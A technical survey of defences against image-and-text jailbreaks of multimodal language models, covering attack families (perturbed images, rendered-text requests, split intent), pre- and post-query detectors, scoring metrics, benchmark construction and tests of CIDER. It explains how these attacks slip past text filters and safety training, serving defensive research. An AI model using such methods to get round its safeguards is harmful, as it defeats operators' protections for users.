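# Pre-query and post-query defences against image-and-text jailbreaks of multimodal language models

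## How image-and-text jailbreaks work and where a defence can act

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train such models to refuse some requests, for instance for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce content that its safety training was meant to prevent. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the first iPhone in 2007 and the tools that lifted Apple's restrictions on it.

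An operator can supplement safety training with a separate check that blocks attacks the training would let through. The model this check protects is the target model. A pre-query defence decides on an input before the target model answers it. A post-query defence reads the answer, either once it is complete or as the model writes it, and decides whether the user gets it. What either kind can catch depends a good deal on how the language model takes in images.

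### From pixels to an answer

The usual design joins three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a set of number lists, one for each small patch of the picture. A projector converts each list into the format that the language model uses for its tokens, the words and word fragments in which it handles text. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. In symbols:

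V = E(x),  Z = W(V),  answer = f([Z ; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, E the encoder, W the projector, q the question, emb(q) its token embeddings, and f the language model. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

The projector can be very simple. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, it is a single trainable matrix between an existing image encoder (CLIP) and an existing chat model (Vicuna). *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the three parts but merges each group of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network. The experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) train only the projector and keep both the encoder and a text-only language model frozen, yet the language model still processes the patches exactly as if they were word tokens. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative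 Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also describes systems in which a separate expert model first translates the image into language.

The projector's output vectors take the place of word vectors but need not match the vector of any actual word, so a filter that searches the typed prompt for dangerous terms cannot check the image. An attacker can also vary pixels almost continuously, whereas text is limited to a fixed vocabulary.

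*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes two usual stages of training. Developers first train the projector alone, then train the projector and the language model together on instructions about images. Both stages aim to produce good answers about images, so unless a developer adds safety training with images, the combined model's refusals come from whatever its language model learned from text.

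### Why refusals learned on text may not carry over

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less often models refuse harmful requests when an image is added. It used 972 samples from MM-SafetyBench, a test set that gives each request in a text-only version and a version with an image. Across four open models, the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31.61% with the image. The rate ended below 5% for LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, and fell from roughly 80% to under 50% for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. It also fell for two commercial models, by 26.02% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.12% for Gemini-3-Flash.

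Models seem to understand the harmful request even when a picture makes them less likely to refuse it, so the failure is probably not just confusion about what the user wants. MMAligner had two models judge whether the paired versions had the same intent, and both judged that they did in at least 97% of cases. Of the answers that were not refusals, between 83% and 98% engaged with the harmful request at least in part. GPT-5.4-mini was the only model used to classify these answers and was also one of the models under test, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the gap is too wide for this to overturn the finding. MMAligner also cites an earlier result that supports it, in which attaching a blank image to a harmful text request could be enough to get an answer that the text alone would not get.

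The simplest explanation for these jailbreaks is that the model learned to read images but was not trained to refuse harmful requests in them. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) collects results in which safety training on text failed to protect against attacks through images. It draws on an idea that Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not reach.

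Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, grant that harmful multimodal examples are scarce in safety training but think scarcity leaves something unexplained, since the same model reliably refuses the same request in text. They looked for the answer in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an answer. Write h(x) for the hidden state of input x at some layer. Their refusal direction is the difference between two averages over harmful text requests:

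r = mean of h(x) over refused requests − mean of h(x) over answered requests

The further the hidden state h(x) lies along r, the closer the model is to refusing. A second direction, the drift g, is the average displacement between a text request and its multimodal version, minus the part along r. In three models, the further inputs had drifted along g, the more the refused and answered requests overlapped along r, and the more attacks succeeded. Guo and colleagues then replaced h(x) with h(x) − λg, which moves the hidden state back towards that of the text version, and attack success generally fell. Because g is perpendicular to r, the change did not simply push the model towards refusal at that layer. Large values of λ damaged ordinary performance, presumably because some of the drift carries information about the image.

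The MMAligner experiments suggest instead that the boundary between refusing and answering stays valid for multimodal inputs, but that most harmful inputs fall on the answering side. When the researchers pushed hidden states across a boundary estimated from text, the models refused even harmless requests. According to Guo and colleagues, however, the boundary itself becomes less reliable as drift grows. The two groups tested different models, and Guo and colleagues included audio and video, so each may be right about the cases it tested. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) takes a finer-grained measurement, comparing individual image tokens in Qwen2-VL with a region of the model's internal space built from unsafe keywords. Tokens from harmful images landed far from that region after projection, and in successful attacks the risk signal weakened further in later layers.

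The disagreement matters in practice for detection. All three studies suggest that a model retains some internal mechanism for recognising harm when it receives an image, and a detector could use signals from that mechanism. But a detector that relied on the model's own refusal boundary, without correcting for the displacement, would probably miss many of the inputs that the model fails to refuse.

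### Three families of attack

A perturbed image contains small, computed pixel changes that steer the model. In a harmless example, a photograph of a cat is altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, but a model describes it as a toaster. In a jailbreak, the changes push the model towards complying with a request instead of towards a wrong label. The attacker usually needs access to the encoder or the whole model to compute them. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker without this access can compute the changes on a similar model and hope that they transfer. The accompanying text can look entirely benign, and some perturbed images work across many different harmful requests. The attack depends on fine pixel detail, so a defender may be able to disrupt it by blurring or rotating the image.

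Rendered text is a request, or part of one, drawn as lettering inside an image. For example, a user might send a white image containing the words "Name three kinds of bread" with the typed message "Please answer the question in the picture." The typed message is unobjectionable, and the language model receives the real question through the image encoder. FigStep, an attack that appears in most of this literature, works this way. Because the request is visible lettering and not a hidden pixel pattern, a person can read it at a glance, and a defence can read it too if it includes character-recognition software.

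A harder case is split intent, where a request's harmful meaning appears only when the image and text are read together. For example, a photograph of a paper aeroplane with the question "How do I make this?" is a request for folding instructions, though neither part contains that request on its own. If the photograph shows something dangerous instead, the same question becomes a harmful request. A check that examines the image and text separately can pass both and miss it.

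Real attacks mix the families. An attacker may render only the sensitive word of a request as an image and type the rest, so the input belongs to both the rendered-text and split-intent families.

### Pre-query and post-query

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector for text and image attacks, introduced the division of defences into pre-query and post-query. Let M be the target model, P the prompt (here the image together with the text) and R = M(P) the response. An attack succeeds if R achieves the attacker's aim. A detector is a function detect(P, R) that returns 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. A pre-query detector must decide without R, because M has not yet produced it, while a post-query detector uses R, with or without P.

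The 2023 version of the JailGuard paper criticises both post-query and pre-query checks. It argues that post-query checks need domain knowledge, because somebody has to specify what a harmful answer looks like, and that differs between chemistry and fraud. They also act only after the model has answered. Researchers had built the pre-query checks of the time for text, so those checks swapped characters in a prompt or measured how odd its wording was, which does nothing about a picture.

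These objections do not all hold equally well today. Acting late uses computing time and makes the user wait, but a check that withholds the answer still keeps the user from seeing it. Post-query checks do need domain knowledge, but a pre-query check that judges whether a question is harmful needs it just as much. The text-only complaint was fair in 2023, when the JailGuard team could find no image defence to compare with their own. The longer 2025 version of their paper included two: Self-reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the model's standing instructions, and ECSO, which uses the multimodal model itself as a judge.

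### Four points at which a check can act

Surveys classify attacks and defences in different ways. Liu and colleagues sort them by whether they act on the system's input, encoder, generator or output. For a detector, the timing of its evidence matters most, and that evidence can become available at four points.

A defence can first act when the raw input arrives. A check at this point examines the image, the text or both, and the target model need not run. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of protective checks for text models, lists the saved computation as a main advantage of this position. It also shows that such checks can be narrow. Early filters measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a string of words is, so they caught attacks that append gibberish but not attacks in fluent prose. A guard model, a separate model trained to label queries or answers as safe or unsafe,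 is a broader option. It can catch split intent only if it takes in the image and the text together.

A second option is to make trial runs of the target model on several altered copies of the input and examine the responses. JailGuard does this, on the premise that small changes disrupt attacks more easily than they disrupt harmless questions. Because the defence judges inputs by the target model's own behaviour, it needs no list of forbidden topics, but it has to run the model several extra times for every input.

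Third, a check can read the target model's internal activity while the model processes the input, before it produces the first word of the answer. The check may use hidden states of the kind Guo and colleagues studied, or gradients, which measure how sensitive a model output is to small changes. Wang and colleagues point out that this generally requires access to the model's internals. A company can run such a check on its own model, but a customer who uses that model through a remote interface cannot.

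The last place a defence can act is the answer itself. A check here can look for keywords, apply a trained classifier or ask another language model to judge the answer. The attacker's disguise matters less at this stage, because a successful attack from any of the three families has to produce harmful content somewhere in the answer. This is the best argument for checking the answer despite the delay.

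The first three points are pre-query and the fourth is post-query. Sources disagree on how to classify trial runs. Wang and colleagues discuss JailGuard among post-processing methods because it compares responses, while its developers describe it as operating before the query stage. By the definition, it is pre-query, because the responses it compares are to altered copies of the input, and it decides before the model has answered the user's actual input. A pre-query defence is therefore not necessarily fast. Among internal checks, a method that reads hidden states before the first word is generated is pre-query, but Circuit Breaking is not, because it interrupts the model when harmful states appear during generation.

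All four points assume that the defender controls the system around the model. The MMAligner paper stresses that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove or disable an external check, which leaves the model's own training as the only protection.

### Measuring a detector on ten inputs

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores ten inputs: four attacks and six harmless questions. The last column shows what the target model would have answered without a detector.

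| Input | Kind | Score | Flagged | Target model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | attack | 0.95 | yes | refusal |
| A2 | attack | 0.80 | yes | harmful |
| A3 | attack | 0.70 | yes | harmful |
| A4 | attack | 0.30 | no | harmful |
| B1 | harmless | 0.75 | yes | ordinary |
| B2 | harmless | 0.60 | yes | ordinary |
| B3 | harmless | 0.40 | no | ordinary |
| B4 | harmless | 0.20 | no | ordinary |
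| B5 | harmless | 0.10 | no | ordinary |
| B6 | harmless | 0.05 | no | ordinary |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly. The detector gets three attacks and four harmless inputs right, so accuracy is 7/10, or 70%.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: 3/5, or 60%.

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 3/4, or 75%.

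The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence flags, refusing ordinary questions as a result. Here it is 2/6, or about 33%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. The four attacks and six harmless inputs here form 24 pairs. A1 and A2 each outscore all six harmless inputs, A3 outscores five, and A4 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of about 0.83. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC near 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

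Attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that obtain the harmful answer. It measures the whole system, because an attack has to get past the detector and also draw harmful content from the target model. Three of the four attacks succeed without the detector (75%), and only A4 succeeds with it (25%). If the target model had refused A4, the attack success rate would have been zero, but the detector's recall would still have been 75%. The rate also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, so two papers with different judges can report different rates for the same answers.

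Accuracy can improve while recall and the attack success rate get worse. With the threshold raised to 0.78, the detector flags only A1 and A2. Both false alarms disappear, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but recall drops to 50% and the attack success rate doubles to 50%.

Recall can also be misleading for post-query checks. The target model refuses A1 unaided, so the check should let that refusal through. If the scorer labels every attack input as something to flag, it counts this correct decision as a miss.

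Accuracy and precision also depend on the proportion of inputs that are attacks. The ten inputs above have the same ratio of attacks to harmless inputs, 1 to 1.5, as the 2025 JailGuard test set. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the detector would flag about 444 harmless inputs for every attack it caught, and precision would fall from 60% to roughly 0.2%.

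## How test sets of image-and-text jailbreaks are built

All these measures depend on which attacks and which harmless questions go into the test. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks in one set may catch only half of those in another, often because of choices the researchers made while collecting the data. JailGuard's developers built their test set twice and described the filtering in detail, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

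### JailGuard's two test sets

In *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) began with 304 items: 80 image attacks, 72 text attacks and an equal number of harmless inputs of each kind. Each image attack paired a perturbed image with a question that breaks usage policies, and the team confirmed that it worked on MiniGPT-4, an open multimodal model. The harmless images and their questions came from MiniGPT-4's public data.

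For the text attacks, the team inserted 30 supposedly harmful questions into known jailbreak templates. The model would always answer some of these questions even without a jailbreak, such as one about using social media to reach more people during an election, so an answer wouldn't show that the jailbreak had worked. The team removed such questions and tested the remaining attacks on GPT-3.5.

The 2025 version has 11,000 items, but only 1,000 include an image. The text part has 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 hijacking attacks (planted instructions that divert a model to another task) and 6,000 harmless questions from public instruction datasets. The image part has 200 perturbed images, 200 rendered-text images and 600 harmless images with questions. The rendered-text images come from MM-SafetyBench, and half show text on a blank background while the other half combine text with a computer-generated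 picture.

To build the jailbreak half of the text attacks, the team generated at least 300 prompts with each automated method, added prompts from more than 50 handwritten templates, and ran them all on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it violated OpenAI's policies and kept only the prompts whose answers scored 5, which meant the model had carried out the harmful instruction without deviation. Two of the paper's authors then spent about ten days each reading the remaining prompts and answers to confirm that the attacks had worked, and a third helped settle disagreements.

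The two readers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.97. This statistic corrects raw agreement for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the readers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both readers accepted 90% of the prompts, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a kappa of 0.97 would require them to agree on about 99.5% of items. So the readers shared a definition of success, but they were colleagues on the same project, and outsiders might define it differently. The team reports kappa only for the text jailbreaks. The image attacks went through the scoring procedure on MiniGPT-4.

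The filter removed almost all the prompts from some methods. The team generated 300 prompts with DeepInception, a jailbreak method that wraps a request in nested fictional scenes, and only two passed the filter. The model had refused most of the others or given answers unrelated to the harmful request.

### What filtering by success does to a score

Filtering like this makes sense because an attack that the target model refuses does no damage. A success filter removes every input like A1 in the ten-input example above.

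When a test set includes only attacks that have already beaten one particular model, recall is the share of those attacks that a detector flags, so it can't be compared with recall on an unfiltered set. For example, a target model might refuse 60 of 100 attacks, and a detector might flag 55 of those 60 and 20 of the 40 that succeed. The detector's recall is then 75% on the full set and 50% on the filtered one, although the same 20 harmful answers get through in both cases.

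The filter also disadvantages some defences more than others, because it keeps only attacks that the undefended target model does not refuse. Self-reminder works by strengthening the model's own refusals, so it is tested only on cases where those refusals have already failed. A guard model that judges the request independently does not have this disadvantage.

The filter may favour JailGuard, which flags an input when the answers to altered copies of it disagree. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an attack that works one time in five can pass the filter by luck. Most altered copies of that attack will then fail while one or two succeed, and JailGuard will flag it. Running each attack several times unaltered would show how large this effect is.

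The selection also determines the mix of attacks. The set has only two DeepInception prompts, so a detector's accuracy on that method can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it barely affects the average over 2,000 jailbreaks. The selection depends on GPT-3.5-Turbo and MiniGPT-4, which are now old models. A newer model may refuse many of these prompts, which would then be labelled "attack" even though they don't work against it.

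### Where the requests and images come from

For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote harmful questions and moved the key phrase of each into an image. For *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) mostly attached images to jailbreaks that already worked on text models. Two other sets concentrate on split intent: SIUO, from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), and *VLSBench*, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024).

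| Test set | Source | Requests | Images | Size | Labels and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 wrote them for 13 scenarios based on company usage policies | Generated picture, black lettering on white, or both | 1,680 questions, 5,040 pairs | GPT-4 judges answers; three engineers compared its judgements with their own |
| JailBreakV-28K | Luo and colleagues | 2,000 queries from eight sources: public datasets, handwritten and GPT-written | Blank, noise, photograph or generated picture; also rendered text | 28,000 pairs | Llama Guard, a guard model, judges answers |
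| SIUO | *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* | People wrote 167; GPT-4o drafted 102 and people edited them | Social media, users' own photographs, public photo collections | 269 pairs | Unanimous approval by the team; two independent researchers reviewed the 167 |
| VLSBench | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2-VL-72B wrote them | Generated pictures and existing image datasets | 2,241 pairs | GPT-4o filtered them, then the authors reviewed them |

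To build MM-SafetyBench, researchers asked GPT-4 for questions that it should refuse, then removed repeats and any question that GPT-4 then answered precisely. They extracted the key phrase from each remaining question. In a harmless example, "List the steps for baking sourdough bread" would yield "sourdough bread". The image is either a picture generated from that phrase, the phrase in black letters on a white page, or a picture with the phrase underneath. The researchers then reworded the typed question to ask for the steps to make the product in the image.

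Liu and colleagues kept questions that a model declined in text, to see whether an image would change the outcome. This is nearly the opposite of JailGuard's filter, which kept attacks that had already succeeded.

MM-SafetyBench also has an awkward definition of harm. Three of its 13 scenarios cover legal, financial and health advice, where an answer counts as unsafe if it lacks a suitable disclaimer and warning. Two more cover politics, where expressing an opinion counts as unsafe. These five scenarios hold 708 of the 1,680 questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gave "unsafe" answers to about 88% of them without any image, weighting each scenario equally, and to about 99% with a picture and lettering. The image had a larger effect in the other eight scenarios, which cover things like fraud and malware, where the rate rose from about 11% to 56%. A detector scored on the full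 set also loses recall whenever it lets through a request for financial advice, even though many operators would want it to allow such requests.

An attack in this set can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues found that some models misread the lettering or just described the picture, so they counted refusals separately from harmful answers.

The JailBreakV-28K team applied several jailbreak methods for text models to their 2,000 queries and obtained 89,940 prompts. They ran every prompt on eight text models, used Llama Guard to judge the answers, and kept the 5,000 prompts that jailbroke the most models. Each of these appears in the set four times, once each with a blank image, random noise, a photograph and a generated picture. The remaining 8,000 items are image attacks made with FigStep and the methods from MM-SafetyBench.

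The selection favours attacks that transfer between models, which helps the set stay relevant to more than one target. But Llama Guard also judged the final results on multimodal models. If it misclassifies a style of harmless answer as harmful, prompts that produce that style are more likely to enter the set and then to count as successes again.

Repeating the prompts with different images also tested whether the image matters, and for these attacks it made little difference. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate was 59.9% with blank images, 60.3% with photographs, 62.1% with noise and 63.2% with generated pictures. So in 20,000 of the 28,000 pairs, the attack is in the text. A detector that ignored images could do very well on most of JailBreakV-28K, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a detector can interpret images.

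### Building requests that need both halves

Items with split intent are much harder to produce in bulk. In one SIUO item, the image is a view down from a rooftop and the text asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. Such items are only loosely jailbreaks, since the user may not be trying to get around any safeguards, but they do test whether a check evaluates the image and text together.

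The SIUO team first wrote items by hand. They either imagined a risky situation and searched for a fitting image, or started from an everyday photograph and looked for words that would make it dangerous. They then tried to automate the work:

1. GPT-4o looked at an image and drafted a question that seemed safe but could lead to harm.
2. It revised the draft to remove anything the image already showed, and to add whatever a reader would need to infer the danger.
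3. GPT-4o-mini answered the question without the image, and GPT-4o discarded the item if the question or that answer was unsafe.
4. People selected and edited what was left.

The team obtained only 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, partly because GPT-4o often refused to write one. The text-only check cut these to 964, and human review cut them to 102, or about one usable item for every twenty images. The reviewers evidently caught many problems that the automated check had missed.

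The safety filters on Azure's GPT-4V service and on Gemini passed about 95% and 96% of SIUO's entries, which supports the claim that the inputs look safe. Two independent researchers also picked the safe one of two reference answers for each handwritten question. They disagreed with the labels on only 1.8% of the questions, which suggests the labels are sound. SIUO's small size is a more serious limitation. With 167 items, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between detectors mean little.

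Hu and colleagues reached 2,241 pairs in VLSBench by automating more of the work and relaxing the requirements for the image, which may openly show a weapon or drugs. The text is always neutral. In one route, GPT-4o used lists of dangerous objects and situations to write an image description and a harmful question. In the other, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote questions for existing images. GPT-4o then reworded each question to hide the danger, and dropped rewordings that still revealed it or had lost the original meaning. For the first route, an image generator drew the picture and Qwen2-VL-72B had it redrawn until it matched the description.

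VLSBench's pictures can be incriminating on their own, so a check that looks only at the image might catch part of the set. Hu and colleagues ran two common detectors of explicit images over the set, and neither flagged any of the images. Such detectors mainly look for sexual content, so this is little evidence about whether an image-only check would catch pictures of guns. SIUO is the cleaner test of intent split between image and text, but VLSBench is large enough to measure smaller differences.

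### When the text gives the image away

VLSBench exists because its developers suspected that the text in earlier sets already revealed what was dangerous in the image. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a safety judge, T the text and I the image. A pair that the judge calls unsafe has leaked if the text alone gets the same verdict:

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

They used a vision version of Llama Guard as the judge, J, and measured two rates on four test sets. R₁ is the share of pairs that J classified as unsafe. R₂ is the share that J classified as unsafe both with and without the image.

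| Test set | R₁ | R₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40 |
| JailBreakV, original queries | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91 |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27 |

In every set, at least 97% of the pairs that the judge recognised as unsafe were recognisable from the text alone. I don't think this proves that the images in these sets are useless, because the judge missed 45% of SafeBench and 69% of the HarmBench part, and a judge that reads images poorly would miss the pairs in which the image matters most. Pairs that the judge never flagged are not counted in R₁ − R₂.

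A training experiment by Hu and colleagues gives stronger support. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on safety examples without images. The model responded safely to 96.40% of SafeBench and 99.64% of VLSafe, about as well as models trained on image-and-text pairs. On VLSBench, it responded safely to only 13.99%, against 35.47% for the best method that used images. Qwen2-VL-7B did much better, but text-only training still scored lower than the best method with images, 67.42% against 78.39%. The older sets and VLSBench were scored by different judges, so the drop in scores between them is less reliable than the gap between the two kinds of training within VLSBench.

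Anyone testing a detector can repeat this check with two runs of the detector, one on the full inputs and one with the images removed. If recall hardly changes, the test set does not measure how the detector handles images.

### Why the harmless half matters

MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K consist entirely of inputs meant to provoke harmful answers. This is enough to measure a model's attack success rate, but testing a detector also requires harmless inputs, because otherwise a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore have to take harmless inputs from other sources, and these tend to look different from the attacks.

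The image part of the 2025 JailGuard set has this problem. Its 600 harmless items come from the training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which consists largely of ordinary photographs. Half of its 400 attacks contain prominent lettering. A detector that flagged any image dominated by lettering, whatever the words said, would catch those 200 attacks and miss the other 200, which are perturbed images. If none of the harmless images is dominated by lettering, it would raise no false alarms and its accuracy would be 80%, compared with 60% for a detector that never flags anything. The best accuracy Zhang and colleagues report for JailGuard on these images is 82.9%.

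The typed text offers another shortcut, because each reworded question in MM-SafetyBench opens with a sentence that gives the location of the missing phrase in the image. A classifier trained on such items could learn to detect only that sentence. The perturbed images may also contain a recognisable noise pattern. A detector that learned all of these cues might score close to 100% without learning to recognise harm. In use, it would block a photographed recipe and pass a dangerous request with a different layout.

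JailGuard does not necessarily rely on such shortcuts. It compares answers rather than training a classifier on the images, so it has fewer opportunities to learn their style. However, Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold and its mix of image alterations on a random 70% of the data, then reported scores on all of it. JailGuard could also flag pages of lettering for their format rather than their harmful content. Blurring or rotating such a page can make the words unreadable, and the answers may then vary whether or not the words were harmful. The test set has no matching harmless pages of lettering that would reveal this error.

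The remedy is to give the harmless examples the same suspicious features as the attacks. *MOSSBench* (2024) does this for content, using harmless queries that multimodal models tend to refuse because something in them looks dangerous. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes the set as 300 image-and-text pairs in three categories: exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. A hypothetical example is a picture of a toy water pistol with a question about how to clean it. A detector that has learned to treat any picture of a gun as an attack will flag this pair, which raises its false positive rate. *MOSSBench* also separates a model's response into perception, reasoning about intent and the safety judgement, to trace where a mistaken refusal begins.

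Solving the lettering problem requires harmless requests in the same black letters on the same white background, and harmless questions attached to images with similar noise, which adding MOSSBench alone would not provide. The same software can easily produce both from a list of ordinary questions.

*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* describes MSSBench as a single set of 1,820 pairs, half safe and half unsafe, in which the visual context determines whether a query is safe to answer. Some pairs concern a chat assistant and others an assistant that acts in a physical setting. A detector that always flags certain words or subjects should gain much less on this set than on one whose safe and unsafe halves were collected separately.

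More detailed labels can also expose a detector's reliance on one modality, which an average score would hide. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels each item by risk scenario, severity of harm and how well the intent is concealed in each modality, and tests 17 models. With labels like these, a researcher can calculate recall separately for items whose text is openly harmful and items whose text looks innocent. A detector that relies mostly on the text should have much higher recall on the first group than on the second.

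## CIDER and DefenSee: checking the image before the model answers

CIDER and DefenSee are pre-query defences that start by examining the image. CIDER checks the pixels for noise computed by an attacker, while DefenSee converts the image into text so that a language model can judge it together with the typed request.

### How CIDER works

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, which is designed to detect perturbed images. CIDER runs before the target model and needs no access to it. It relies on the idea that when an attacker computes pixel changes to get a harmful request answered, those changes also move the image closer to the meaning of the request.

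To measure this closeness, an encoder first converts the image and the typed query into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), then measures how close two embeddings a and b are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Xu and colleagues first tried the idea on 40 harmful queries, five perturbed images and five ordinary photographs. For any given query, the perturbed image was almost always more similar to it than the photograph was. But similarity also varied a lot from query to query, so no single cut-off separated the two kinds of image. They therefore compared each image with a cleaned copy of itself, in four steps:

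1. Encode the typed query and the image as it arrived.
2. Run a denoiser on the image for 350 iterations and save a copy every 50. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures in small steps.
3. Encode each saved copy k and compute how far its similarity to the query has dropped:

d_k = cos(E_text, E_image) − cos(E_text, E_denoised,k)

4. If any d_k exceeds a threshold τ, return a fixed refusal. Otherwise, send the original image and query to the target model.

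In a hypothetical example, a perturbed image's similarity to the query falls from 0.30 to 0.24 after denoising, while a photograph's falls from 0.21 to 0.20. The drops are 0.06 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.03 would flag only the perturbed image.

CIDER uses the denoised copies only for measurement. Xu and colleagues also tried giving the target model the denoised image instead of refusing the query. This barely affected ordinary tasks, but it stopped far fewer attacks because denoising weakens a perturbation without removing it.

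CIDER sets τ so that 95% of clean pairs pass, a false positive rate of 5%. A "clean pair" is an unaltered photograph with a harmful query. CIDER therefore doesn't judge whether a request is harmful, and it is meant to let through a dangerous question typed under an unaltered holiday photo.

### Detection, running cost and lost ability

The main test used 800 query-image pairs, made from 160 harmful queries and perturbed images from a published attack by Qi and colleagues. That is only five images per query, so the test covered many more requests than perturbations. CIDER's recall was 79.69% on this test, 81.37% with queries from another dataset, and 93.87% against a second perturbation method, ImgJP. Both attacks predate CIDER, so neither was designed to withstand its denoiser.

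CIDER reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It let about a fifth of the image-and-text pairs through, so those attacks must have failed on LLaVA-1.5 without its help. The images it missed may have carried weaker perturbations.

CIDER added about 1.02 seconds per input, raising LLaVA-1.5's time from 6.39 to 7.41 seconds. The extra time doesn't grow with the length of the answer. JailGuard, which runs the target model on several altered copies of the input, took 53.21 seconds on the same model.

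The loss on ordinary tasks was much larger. Scores on MM-Vet, a set of 218 harmless image tasks, dropped by roughly 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to refusing every flagged input outright, and suggest several thresholds with milder responses. But a 5% false positive rate should not lower scores by 30%, so the threshold evidently doesn't keep to that rate on ordinary questions.

The choice of clean pairs probably explains this. A photograph of a dog has little to do with a question about explosives, so their similarity starts low and can fall only a little. A question about the dog's breed is much closer to the photograph, and denoising can blur the details that made them similar, so the harmless pair may show a larger drop than an attack. Scores fell most on recognition, knowledge and writing tasks and hardly at all on reading text, spatial questions and mathematics, which fits this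 explanation.

### What denoising should miss, and the tests so far

Rendered text should get past CIDER. The lettering is the image's content, so a good denoiser keeps it and the embedding hardly changes. The typed part of the prompt is also usually neutral, so the query contains little harmful meaning for the image to resemble. Split-intent attacks should get past for the same reasons, since the image can be an unaltered photograph and the question innocuous.

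Xu and colleagues say CIDER's effect on attacks without computed perturbations is uncertain, and they recommend character recognition for text in images. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison that shares two authors with the CIDER paper, tested CIDER only against perturbed images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested CIDER on rendered text. They drew harmful requests in six image formats, including plain lettering, flowcharts and grids, and set the threshold on harmless questions also drawn as images. CIDER's AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 1.0% of the attacks. It caught half of them only when it also blocked half of the harmless images.

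This is what the logic predicts, and the harmless images were a fair match for the attacks. But Zhang and colleagues later found that their version of CIDER had computed similarity in the wrong embedding space, and they have not repeated the test since fixing it. Their version also used a simpler denoiser than the original. They do not present the result as evidence about the published method, so it supports the prediction only weakly.

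An earlier outside test raises doubts about perturbed images too. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested CIDER on five attacks against three models, with ordinary questions about pictures as the harmless inputs.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM (perturbed image) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
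| UMK (perturbed image) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| MML (manipulated prompt) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| JOOD (manipulated prompt) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| HADES (manipulated prompt) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The figures are AUROC, so a value below 0.5 means that harmless inputs tended to score higher than attacks. VAJM is the attack by Qi and colleagues that CIDER's developers used in their main test. CIDER's recall in that test was 79.69% at a 5% false positive rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.797, or about 0.76, because recall can't fall as the threshold is lowered. Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC well below 0.76 on two of the three models.

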